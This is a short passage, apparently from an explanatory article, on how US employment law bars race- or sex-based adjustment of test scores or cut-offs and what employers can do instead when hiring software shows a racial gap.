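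The same law limits how employers can correct a gap. It forbids them to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose software recommends too few Black applicants therefore can't lower the cut-off for them, but it can look for a different test or a model that has a smaller gap when the same cut-off applies to everyone.
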